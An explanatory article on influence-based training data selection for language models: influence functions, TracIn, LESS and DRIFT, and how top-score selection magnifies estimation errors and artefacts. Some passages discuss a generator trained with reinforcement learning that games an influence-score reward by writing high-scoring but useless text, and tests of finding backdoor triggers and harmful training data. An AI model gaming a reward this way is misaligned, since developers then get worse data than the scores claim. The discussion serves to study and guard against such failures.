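# Optimising training data for estimated influence: how it works, and when it rewards artefacts

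## What an influence score measures and how it is used to choose data

A machine-learning model learns its abilities from training examples, and some examples contribute more to a given ability than others. Training data attribution is the field that tries to measure these contributions. Its basic tool is the influence score, an estimate of how much training on an example would change a chosen measure of the model's behaviour. For language models, the measure is usually the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct text. Researchers compute the loss on a reference set, which many papers call the validation set. This is a small set of examples that represent the ability they care about.

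Researchers first used influence scores to explain models, by looking for the training examples behind a particular prediction. Developers now also use the scores to choose training data. They can score every example in a large pool, keep the highest-scoring ones and train a model, called the target model, on them. They can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. This can train one language model to write training examples for another. Both methods maximise an estimate, so it matters how the estimate works and what it leaves out.

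### The retraining effect

Every influence score stands in for a quantity that anyone with enough computing power could measure directly. Train a model on a dataset and record its loss on the reference set. Take one example out, train again from the start, and record the loss again. The difference is the retraining effect of that example:

retraining effect = loss after training without the example − loss after training with it

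If the loss is 1.30 with the example and 1.32 without it, the retraining effect is 0.02, and the positive sign means the example helped. The same subtraction works for a group of examples removed together and for measures other than the loss. Some papers call the result the leave-one-out effect or the oracle score.

Training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and a run with an example differs from a run without it partly by chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose comparing the whole spread of outcomes over many runs with the example and without it. The most familiar comparison is the difference between the two averages, but it can miss a change in uncertainty. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal shifted the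 average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

Besides removing an example, a developer might give a document slightly more weight or replace the whole mixture of data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that an estimate made for one of these changes does not carry over to the others. A document's effect can also change during training. A document that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has that ability, and one that did nothing early in training may become useful later. A large retraining effect in a finished run therefore does not guarantee that more of the same data would help next time.

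The main obstacle is the compute required, since measuring every example's effect takes one retraining per example. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) chose from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, so direct measurement would have taken about 270,000 fine-tuning runs, before any repeats to average out chance. Even checking a scoring method against retraining takes so much compute for large language models that, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), researchers also judge such methods by how well they work in applications like data selection.

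### Influence functions

A gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on an example. Training steps the opposite way. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, use gradients to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to modern machine learning. They imagine giving an example a tiny amount of extra weight and work out how far the best parameters would shift. The score that follows is

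influence score = rᵀ H⁻¹ g

The factor on the right, g, is the gradient of the training example: which way, and how hard, the example pushes on the parameters.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push where the loss curves sharply and stretches it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points, which is stronger the more a shift would raise the loss across those points.

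The remaining factor, r, is the gradient of the reference-set loss. Its dot product with the shift in the parameters gives the change in that loss.

With this choice of sign, a positive score means that the example lowers the reference-set loss. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they report how the loss changes as the example gains weight, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive version. Removing one example from a dataset of n changes its weight by −1/n, so the score divided by n is the predicted change in reference-set loss after retraining without that example.

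Koh and Liang tested the prediction on logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained to recognise handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest scores, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Logistic regression suits the theory because it has a single best set of parameters, which training can find. Large neural networks usually break the theory's assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula needs a true minimum of the loss, with upward curvature in every direction, but a neural network's loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train to convergence. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work that found practical influence calculations track a different quantity, roughly how a model responds when it has to stay close to its current parameters.

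The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with p parameters, it has p² entries, or about 49 quintillion for 7 billion parameters. Researchers either approximate it or replace it with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in all directions. With the identity matrix, the score reduces to r · g, the dot product of the two gradients. This dot product, or the cosine of the angle between the gradients, is an influence score called gradient similarity, which takes little compute.

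### TracIn

Gradient similarity can also be justified without the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single step of training. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, a step on an example moves the parameters by −ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the reference-set loss falls by about η(r · g). Training on the example therefore lowers that loss when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative.

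Their method, TracIn, adds up these falls over the course of training. In the idealised version, with one example per step, the score of an example is the actual drop in loss at every step that used it. The scores of all the training examples then sum exactly to the total drop between the start and the end of training. Computing this would mean replaying the whole run, so in practice Garima and colleagues use k checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

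TracIn score = η₁(r₁ · g₁) + η₂(r₂ · g₂) + … + ηₖ(rₖ · gₖ)

Here r₁ and g₁ are the gradients at the first checkpoint, and so on. On a small digit classifier, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so the small-step approximation worked well there. To save computing, researchers often use only the last checkpoint, a shortcut that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls GradDot.

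TracIn divides the credit for one training run among its examples, while the retraining effect compares that run with one trained without a given example. If a dataset contains the same example twice, deleting either copy may change almost nothing, so each has a retraining effect near zero, even though TracIn can give both a high score.

Garima and colleagues point out that the formula can also be read as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each of the checkpoints. On this reading, the example need not belong to the training data. Developers rely on this reading when they score an unused pool or text that a model has just written.

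### LESS

Xia and colleagues adapted TracIn to choose instruction-tuning data, the instructions and answers that developers use to train a raw language model to follow requests. Their method, LESS, has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a scoring model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, that is, four passes over those data, and save a checkpoint after each. To keep this cheap, Xia and colleagues use LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them.
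2. At each checkpoint, compute for every example in the pool the update that the Adam optimiser would make, and compress it to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it with a random matrix. Such random projections roughly preserve dot products.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of the reference examples at the same checkpoints, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
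4. Take the cosine between each compressed update and each subtask's average gradient, weight it by the learning rate and add up over the four checkpoints. An example's final score is its highest score on any subtask. Keep the top 5% of the pool.

The first step includes a warm-up run because TracIn needs checkpoints from training, and these depend on training data that the developer has not yet chosen.

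The second step uses Adam's update because developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain SGD. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so its step can point in quite a different direction from the gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a correction for the optimiser in a related method that follows every step of training. On the language model Llama 3.2-1B, at the lowest learning rate they tried, accounting for AdamW, a variant of Adam, raised the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 between the method's estimates and the measured effect of leaving an example out of one update.

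The fourth step uses the cosine to correct for answer length. An answer's gradient is the average of the gradients of its tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and Xia and colleagues found that this average tends to be larger for shorter answers. With the plain dot product, LESS heavily favoured short examples, and the resulting models were markedly worse.

Computing the gradient features took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but choosing data for a new task then takes less than a minute. The model used for scoring can differ from the model being trained. Xia and colleagues also used scores from Llama-2-7B to choose data for the larger Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, a model from another family.

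### Dot product and cosine compared

A small example shows how much the choice between dot product and cosine can matter. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is r = (4, 3), which has length 5. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients.

| Candidate | Gradient g | Length of g | Dot product r · g | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
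| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 12 | 0.8 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10 | 30 | 0.6 |

The dot product ranks the candidates C, B, A, while cosine similarity ranks them A, B, C. The rankings differ because A's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the reference gradient but is short, while C's points well away from it but is very long.

Neither order is always correct. Under SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, the dot product predicts that a step on C lowers the reference-set loss by 0.30 and a step on A lowers it by 0.05. If the small-step approximation holds, C is the better choice. But the approximation omits a term that grows with the square of the step, and C's step is ten times as long as A's. If the reference-set loss has a second derivative of 60 along the second parameter, the omitted term for C is ½ × 60 × 0.1² = 0.30, which cancels the predicted gain. For A, the omitted term is about 0.001.

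The inverse Hessian would give yet another order. If the training loss has a second derivative of 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, the influence-function scores are 12 for B, 3.38 for A and 3 for C.

The cosine ignores gradient length, which keeps very long gradients from dominating the scores. But length can carry information. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, and the cosine can still rank it first. The cosine also doesn't always remove the effect of length. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the length works only if scores grow in proportion to it. In the paper's measurements, scores often scaled with length raised to a power other than 1, so the method estimates that power for each task and corrects for it instead.

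### Metagradients

A metagradient is the derivative of a quantity measured after training, such as the reference-set loss, with respect to something set before training, such as the weight of one example. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes metagradients exactly by working backwards through every step of a training run, whereas LESS uses gradients at a few checkpoints.

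### Explaining, selecting and rewarding

Researchers put influence scores to three different uses, and the same error does more damage in some of them than in others.

The oldest use of influence scores is to explain a model's output by pointing a person to training examples worth looking at. Garima and colleagues gave a tenth of the images in a standard dataset wrong labels, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first fifth of the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test on language models. They removed all sentences with a certain grammatical construction or fact from the training data and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores could find them. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant,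 but many did not contain the construction or fact itself. A person reading the list can notice and discount such sentences.

Selecting from a fixed pool removes that person from the loop. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write out the goal: among all subsets of a given size, find the one that gives a model trained on it the lowest expected loss on the target task. Nobody can solve this directly. The developer does not have the examples the model will meet in use, and there are far too many subsets to try. Methods like LESS therefore make do with substitutes:

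- The reference set takes the place of the task. For TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, Xia and colleagues used nine reference examples, one per language.
- Scores for single examples take the place of training on whole subsets. The developer then applies top-k selection, which means keeping the k examples with the highest scores, each scored on its own.
- Estimates take the place of retraining effects.

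If the reference set covers several tasks, the developer must also decide how to combine the scores. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* that scores can be orders of magnitude larger on some tasks than on others. Taking each example's highest score, as LESS does, favours the tasks whose scores happen to be large. The researchers therefore put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

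The newest use of influence scores is to reward a generator, a language model trained to write training examples for the target model. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. One reads a source document and writes a rubric, a set of instructions for making a good question from it. The other follows the rubric to write a question and an answer. The reward is the pair's influence score, computed on the target model as in LESS, or a fixed penalty if the pair fails basic checks on format, triviality and safety. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write rubrics that lead to higher rewards, while the second model stays unchanged.

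Selecting from a pool limits how far a developer can push the score, because every candidate existed before the scoring began. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, since it can train a generator to write text that appears in no pool and to keep changing that text in whatever way raises the score.

### Goodhart's law and the three failures

A Goodhart failure occurs when a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. The name comes from Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Influence scores are open to this problem. Fan and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between a dataset's average influence score and the accuracy of a model trained on it, and they use this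 to justify making the score a reward. However, the correlation describes the datasets they compared, and it may not hold for data that a generator has learned to write to score well.

With influence scores, choosing data can go wrong in three ways:

- **The estimate is wrong.** The score differs from the retraining effect, for example because of an artefact, a feature such as an abnormally large gradient that raises an example's score without making it more useful for training.
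- **The examples do not add up as a set.** Each example may help on its own while the whole set helps much less than the scores suggest, as with two duplicates, which Xia and colleagues note that LESS would count as twice the benefit.
- **The target is not what was wanted.** The data lower the reference-set loss but the model does not get correspondingly better at the task, as when Nayak and colleagues compared sets of 500 examples and found that those chosen by text similarity beat those chosen with LESS gradients on four of five tasks despite a much higher reference-set loss.

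Each of these failures can be detected with a different experiment. Retraining with and without single examples shows whether the individual estimates are wrong. If those estimates are sound but training on the full selection lowers the reference-set loss by less than they predict, the examples' effects are not additive. If the reference-set loss falls as predicted but performance on fresh test questions does not improve, the reference-set loss is a poor target.

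## Why choosing the highest scores magnifies estimation errors

Influence scores can be too high or too low. These errors may balance out across the whole pool, but a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring examples keeps mostly overestimates. An example can reach the top because it is useful or because its score has a large positive error, and both reasons apply to some degree for most examples at the very top.

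### Usefulness plus error

A simple model shows how large this effect is:

score = usefulness + error

Usefulness is what the developer wants to know, the example's retraining effect averaged over training runs. Error is everything else in the score. Suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. An example with score s and usefulness u must have an error of s − u. The probability of that combination is proportional to

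exp(−u² / 2var(usefulness)) × exp(−(s − u)² / 2var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For a fixed s this is again a bell curve in u, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, u / var(usefulness) = (s − u) / var(error). Solving for u gives

expected usefulness = s × var(usefulness) / [var(usefulness) + var(error)]

If the scores do not average zero, s is the distance from their mean.

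Suppose usefulness has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 2. The variances are then 1 and 4, so an example's expected usefulness is 1/5 of its score. An example that scores 5 has an expected usefulness of 1 and an expected error of 4. At a score of 10, these double to 2 and 8. In this model, a stricter cutoff therefore always gives better data, but the improvement is smaller than the increase in scores.

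*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same formula to language models trained on a learned reward. In its experiments, the true reward did not always rise with the learned one, so independent normal noise could not fully explain the results. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error weakens the link between measure and goal only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, measure and goal can become negatively correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent, and gives a case with extreme errors in which the goal's expected value falls back to zero as selection gets stricter.

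### A pool with a few artefacts

Even a small group of bad examples with inflated scores can make stricter selection worse. Suppose 1% of the same pool consists of artefacts with a mean usefulness of −1, and some feature adds 8 to their scores. They then score 7 on average, while ordinary examples average 0. The spreads stay the same. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

| Examples kept | Share that are artefacts | Average score | Average usefulness | Average usefulness if the pool had no artefacts |
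|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10% | 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Top twentieth | 18% | 5.3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Top hundredth | 66% | 7.7 | −0.05 | 1.19 |
| Top thousandth | over 99% | 10.9 | −0.20 | 1.51 |

A pool of 10,000 contains 100 artefacts and 9,900 ordinary examples. The top hundredth, which starts at a score of about 6.05, contains about 66 of the artefacts and only about 34 of the ordinary examples. Those ordinary examples have an average usefulness of 1.35, but the artefacts average −0.75. Together they are slightly worse than a random draw from the pool, which averages −0.01, although a developer who looks only at the average score sees steady improvement.

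A check on the whole pool would hardly reveal the problem, because the artefacts only lower the correlation between score and usefulness from 0.45 to 0.40. To find out whether the highest-scoring examples are useful, a developer has to test some of them.

When artefacts are rarer, selection has to be stricter before they do much harm. If they are 0.1% of the pool, they make up only 8% of the top hundredth, where average usefulness is 1.05. In the top thousandth, their share rises to 45% and average usefulness drops to 0.60. A smaller bonus also reduces the harm. If artefacts are 1% of the pool and their bonus is 4, they make up 15% of the top hundredth and average usefulness is 0.99.

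### The gap between influence functions and retraining

Some of the error arises because influence functions predict a small adjustment to a finished model, whereas retraining starts again from the beginning. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the resulting gap into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because a neural network has many good solutions. Training that continues from the finished parameters can reach a different one from training that starts afresh.
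- The proximity gap comes from damping, a constant λ that researchers add to the Hessian so that they can invert it. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap comes from stopping early. Further training would change the model even if nobody removed an example.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
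- Solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian step only approximately.

The first three parts were the largest in every kind of neural network that Bae and colleagues tested. They concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

average D(θ, θₛ) − L(z, θ)/N + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

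Here θₛ denotes the trained model's parameters and N the number of training examples. D measures how far the predictions on a training example have moved from the trained model's, and L(z, θ) is the loss on the removed example z. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, as if the model were forgetting it. The other two terms keep the predictions and parameters close to those of the trained model.

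On five networks that classify images of digits, the influence estimates correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99. Their correlations with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and retraining from the finished parameters gave only slightly better correlations, from −0.28 to 0.51. Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples, one at a time, and retrained once for each, so chance may explain part of the mismatch with retraining.

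Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Choosing training data is a more demanding use of the estimate, because the developer then trains on the selected data. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rises sharply as more examples are removed. LESS keeps 5% of a pool and so removes 95%, a far larger change than the formula describes.

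More damping would reduce the linearisation and solver errors but widen the proximity gap. Wang and colleagues try to narrow the gap by replacing the answers in the reference set with ones the model wrote itself, because a model has to change less to fit its own answers.

### Large steps and long runs

Methods that follow the training run step by step do not need a converged model. Their errors come from approximating the effect of each step as linear and adding up the results. Deng and colleagues found that the error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Even after they corrected for the optimiser, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects on Llama 3.2-1B fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when they raised the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000006.

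*MAGIC* (2025) uses metagradients to predict almost exactly how a model's outputs change with its training data, so much of the estimation error is avoidable, at least in the settings it covers. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of the method in small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. They removed groups of text blocks from the training data, retrained, and compared the measured and predicted changes in loss. In a model with 152 million parameters, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step stretches of training.

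Over the full run of a smaller model, about 30,500 steps, the calculation overflowed and 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Clipping the metagradients fixed the overflow, but the rank correlation was then only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance. Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint, a score that takes much less compute, had a correlation near zero even over short stretches of training.

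### High dimension

Influence functions also tend to underestimate effects when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The Hessian in the formula includes curvature from the example that the developer wants to remove. Removing the example also removes that curvature, so the parameters shift further than the formula predicts. The error is small when thousands of examples constrain each parameter, but it can be large in high dimension, where one example may supply most of the curvature in some direction.

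Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by using the Hessian without the example. For logistic regression, the correction is a division:

rescaled influence = influence / (1 − h)

The number h, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the example's share of the curvature. A leverage of 0.01 changes the estimate by about 1%, while a leverage of 0.5 doubles it.

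If all examples had the same leverage, every estimate would be too small by the same factor and the ranking would still be correct. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why influence functions often rank groups of examples well despite underestimating their effects. In one of their tests, with a classifier of cats and dogs, the ranking failed too. They removed groups of images chosen in several ways, some at random and some by similarity, and the relation between predicted and actual effects was different for each way of choosing. The rescaled version of influence functions remained accurate.

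The correction matters particularly for bad data. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled images to a training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, the ordinary formula underestimated how much each one changed the model. A selection method with the same bias would underestimate the harm from such examples. So far the evidence comes only from logistic regression, and the correction still needs the inverse Hessian.

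### Randomness between training runs

An influence score that is accurate for one training run can be badly wrong for the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier on the same data in two orders that differed only in which of two images came first. One of the images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second.

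Lee and colleagues found the same problem in their language models. When they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the runs' rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09, although such rankings predicted the effects of retraining well within their own run. A developer who scores data on one run and trains the target model in another therefore has to count the run-specific part of the score as error. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were repeatedly over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

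Tests within a single run do not expose this kind of error. For that reason, *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects language models, repeated its influence calculations with the documents in different orders. Every run passed its own retraining check with a perfect rank correlation, so the check could not have shown whether the scores would carry over to another run.

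Averaging scores over several runs reduces the random part of the error. In the model above, if all the error were independent between runs, averaging four runs would cut its variance from 4 to 1. The expected usefulness of a high-scoring example would then rise from one fifth of its score to one half. Averaging does not remove an artefact that raises the score in every run.

### Li and colleagues' tests on language models

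These doubts led Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) to test influence functions directly on large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on datasets where they already knew which examples should be influential. They compared three gradient-based methods with RepSim, which uses no gradients and instead compares the model's internal activations on two texts. Two of the gradient-based methods approximate the Hessian, and the third leaves it out.

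The first experiment mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and tested which training example each method ranked as most influential on a harmful answer. When half of the data was harmful, the three gradient methods ranked a harmful example first in 92.5% to 95% of cases on Llama2. When only 8% was harmful, they did so in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, no better than a random guess. RepSim stayed near 98%. With more harmless examples, one of them is more likely to have a positive error large enough to put it first.

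The other two experiments tested whether the methods could find training examples that shared a test example's class or its backdoor trigger (a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour). On Llama2, the gradient methods identified the right kind of arithmetic problem at least 98% of the time. They identified the right emotion only 27% to 33% of the time, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. The gradient methods found the trigger in about 72% of cases when there was only one, and did much worse when there were several.

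These experiments measure whether the top example looks like the right kind, not how it affects the model in retraining. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the selected data, and RepSim's choices gave better results on two of three datasets and tied on the third, the arithmetic problems.

They suggested three causes. The first is that in large models, damping can make the inverse Hessian almost equal to the identity matrix, so methods that use it behave like gradient similarity. The second is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. Finally, they argued that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama2's parameters by the same distance but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This last argument is weak because an influence score depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length, and two shifts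 of equal length can have opposite effects on the reference-set loss.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues used default settings, which average the scores over all layers of the model. When Vitel and Chhabra used the scores to filter out noisy data and then retrained, they got better results from the middle attention layers, and often from combining ranks or votes instead of averaging. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion, because activation similarity can beat gradient methods that need more compute, but the ranking of the methods changed with the task.

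*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges RepSim most directly. Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented facts that it could have learned only from certain documents, and RepSim was poor at finding those documents in every setting. Most gradient methods also did badly, which they traced to the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the usual loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1, so the tokens that taught it contribute almost nothing to the score.

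When they removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of source documents that a plain gradient dot product found rose from 1% to 100% in one test. Better approximations of the Hessian can also help. In Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiments, K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. The evidence shows that the accuracy of influence functions on language models depends heavily on the task and on details of the calculation. It no longer supports a general claim that they fail, but a method that passed one test may still fail on different data.

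### Selecting from a pool and searching with a generator

A fixed pool limits how much damage estimation errors can do. If 1% of the pool consists of artefacts, the highest-scoring tenth cannot contain more than 10% artefacts, however high they score. The largest error also grows only slowly with the size of the pool. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 270,000 is on average about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. In a pool ten times as large, it is about 5.1.

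Neither limit applies to a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a generator starts by writing the same mixture as the invented pool, 1% artefacts and 99% ordinary examples. If training shifts it towards artefacts until it writes nothing else, its average score rises from 0.07 to 7 while average usefulness falls from −0.01 to −1. Each step in that direction earns a higher reward. The danger is smaller when a developer samples many texts from an unchanged generator and keeps the highest-scoring ones, because the mixture stays the same and the developer is still choosing from a pool.

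The generator can also produce text unlike any data used to test the score. Validation studies compare estimates with the results of retraining on existing data, often on random groups of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins's results on cats and dogs show that, even within one dataset, the relation between estimated and actual effects can depend on how researchers choose the examples. Generated text may differ from the validation data far more than such groups differ from each other. For instance, its gradients may be so large that a small-step approximation no longer holds.

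Developers use a generator because the same freedom may let it write examples more useful than any in the pool. They can keep the generator close to its starting point or reject text that fails fixed checks, but those checks catch only problems that somebody anticipated. A more reliable test is to retrain periodically on samples of the generator's current output during its training.

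## Features that raise a score without making an example useful

Researchers have found four features of language-model data that can raise an influence score without making an example more useful: a large gradient, a short response, a particular wording or layout, and a match with a task on which all scores happen to be high. They have proposed a correction for each. Compared with using uncorrected scores, the corrections raised average benchmark results by between less than 1 point and almost 4 points, so some artefacts do much more harm than others.

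### Gradient size

As the earlier comparison with the cosine showed, the dot product favours examples with very long gradients. Text with a low probability under the model tends to produce such gradients, and malformed text often has a low probability.

The problem gets worse as training continues. *TAKE* (2026), a paper on condensing text datasets, explains that a model near the end of training already predicts clean examples well, so their gradients are close to zero. Noisy or difficult examples then dominate self-influence scores, which measure an example's effect on its own loss. Without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient. A score against a separate reference set also depends on the gradient's direction, but long gradients still affect it.

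Wang and colleagues studied this problem in two 7-billion-parameter models that had finished training. Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT is a general assistant trained on 1.92 million examples, and OpenR1-Distill-7B is a reasoning model trained on 349,000. More training on the same mixture no longer lowered either model's loss. The researchers scored each model's training data, then trained the model further on the top-scoring 10%.

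One of the highest-scoring examples had a long prompt about writing a television comedy. Its whole response was a placeholder, "To be determined following the aforementioned steps". Wang and colleagues also describe a trivia question answered with "Ketchup" followed by a string of random letters, and a question in Somali answered with a number and a row of dots. The table shows where each example ranked in the pool.

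| Response | Dot product | Cosine | DRIFT's debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | top 0.004% | top 1.7% | top 24.6% |
| "Ketchup" and random letters | top 0.04% | top 2.8% | top 34.0% |
| Number and row of dots | top 0.06% | top 2.2% | top 37.7% |

A developer who keeps the top 10% by cosine would train on all three examples. With DRIFT's correction, all three fall outside the selection.

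The cosine is the right correction only if scores grow in proportion to gradient length. To test this, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms for each reference task:

log|S| ≈ a + β log‖g‖

Here S is the dot-product score, ‖g‖ is the length of the example's compressed gradient, and a is a constant. Proportional growth would give β = 1. For OpenR1, β was between 0.92 and 1.24, so the cosine was nearly right. For Olmo3, it was between 2.00 and 2.30. An example with a gradient ten times as long therefore typically had a score 100 to 200 times as large, and the cosine removes only a factor of ten. DRIFT removes the whole trend:

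debiased score = sign(S) × exp(log|S| − β log‖g‖) = S / ‖g‖^β

It then adds up an example's debiased scores over the tasks.

β can be near 2 because the dot product depends on the cosine between the example's gradient and the reference gradient, as well as on gradient length. If the direction stayed the same, the dot product would be proportional to length and β would be 1. A β above 1 means that examples with longer gradients also tend to line up more closely with the reference gradient, or with its opposite. Part of that alignment may reflect real usefulness, and the correction removes it along with the artefact.

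Dividing by a high power of the gradient's length can also inflate the scores of examples with tiny gradients. Candidate A in the earlier comparison of dot product and cosine had a gradient of length 1 and a dot product of 5, so with β = 2 its debiased score is 5. An example with a gradient in the same direction but a tenth as long has a dot product of 0.5 and a debiased score of 50. For this reason, Wang and colleagues exclude the 10% of examples with the smallest gradients.

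DRIFT's reference set contains the model's own answers to questions from four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. The model writes 8 or 32 answers to each question, and the method gives correct answers a positive weight and incorrect ones a negative weight. A training example scores well if it pushes the model towards its correct answers and away from its incorrect ones.

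Wang and colleagues compared the resulting models on eight benchmarks. Four matched the sources of the reference questions and four did not.

| Data for further training | Olmo3, all eight | Olmo3, four unmatched | OpenR1, all eight | OpenR1, four unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.17 | 25.49 | 57.23 | 46.24 |
| Random 10% | 38.88 | 25.04 | 57.40 | 46.65 |
| The model's own correct answers | 37.72 | 23.59 | 49.33 | 36.39 |
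| DSIR (statistics of short phrases) | 34.36 | 22.79 | 56.24 | 45.43 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 39.59 | 26.15 | 57.32 | 46.54 |
| QuRating (quality ratings by a model) | 39.53 | 26.04 | 57.78 | 47.05 |
| RDS (similar internal activations) | 38.92 | 25.36 | 57.63 | 46.91 |
| LESS | 37.43 | 23.65 | 57.28 | 46.44 |
| Influence scores with the cosine | 38.73 | 24.97 | 57.85 | 47.69 |
| DRIFT | 40.12 | 26.63 | 58.66 | 48.73 |

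DRIFT had the best average on both models and beat random selection by about 1.2 points on each. But on Olmo3, simple word matching came within 0.53 points of DRIFT without computing any gradients.

Wang and colleagues repeated the Olmo3 experiment with the same reference set and different corrections to find out how much the debiasing contributed. With no correction, the average was 39.26. The cosine raised it to 39.98, and DRIFT's correction raised it to 40.12. A single value of β for all tasks gave 39.91, slightly less than the cosine.

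The total gain from debiasing is thus 0.86 points, of which the cosine provides 0.72. This suggests that malformed examples did little harm in this experiment. Even the uncorrected selection, with the placeholder near the very top, beat random selection by 0.38 points. The cosine kept all three malformed examples and DRIFT's correction dropped them, yet the two averages differ by only 0.14 points. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs, so chance could explain this difference. The correction also reorders the rest of the pool, so the gain does not isolate the effect of removing malformed examples.

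There are two likely reasons the harm was small. First, the top 10% of Olmo3's pool contains about 192,000 examples, and a thousand malformed ones would make up only 0.5% of them. Second, Wang and colleagues packed many short examples into sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, so a response of ten tokens had much less weight in training than one of a thousand. An influence score for a single example doesn't reflect this. They tried correcting the scores for packing, but this raised the average only to 39.57 and moved the "Ketchup" example even higher, to the top 0.008%.

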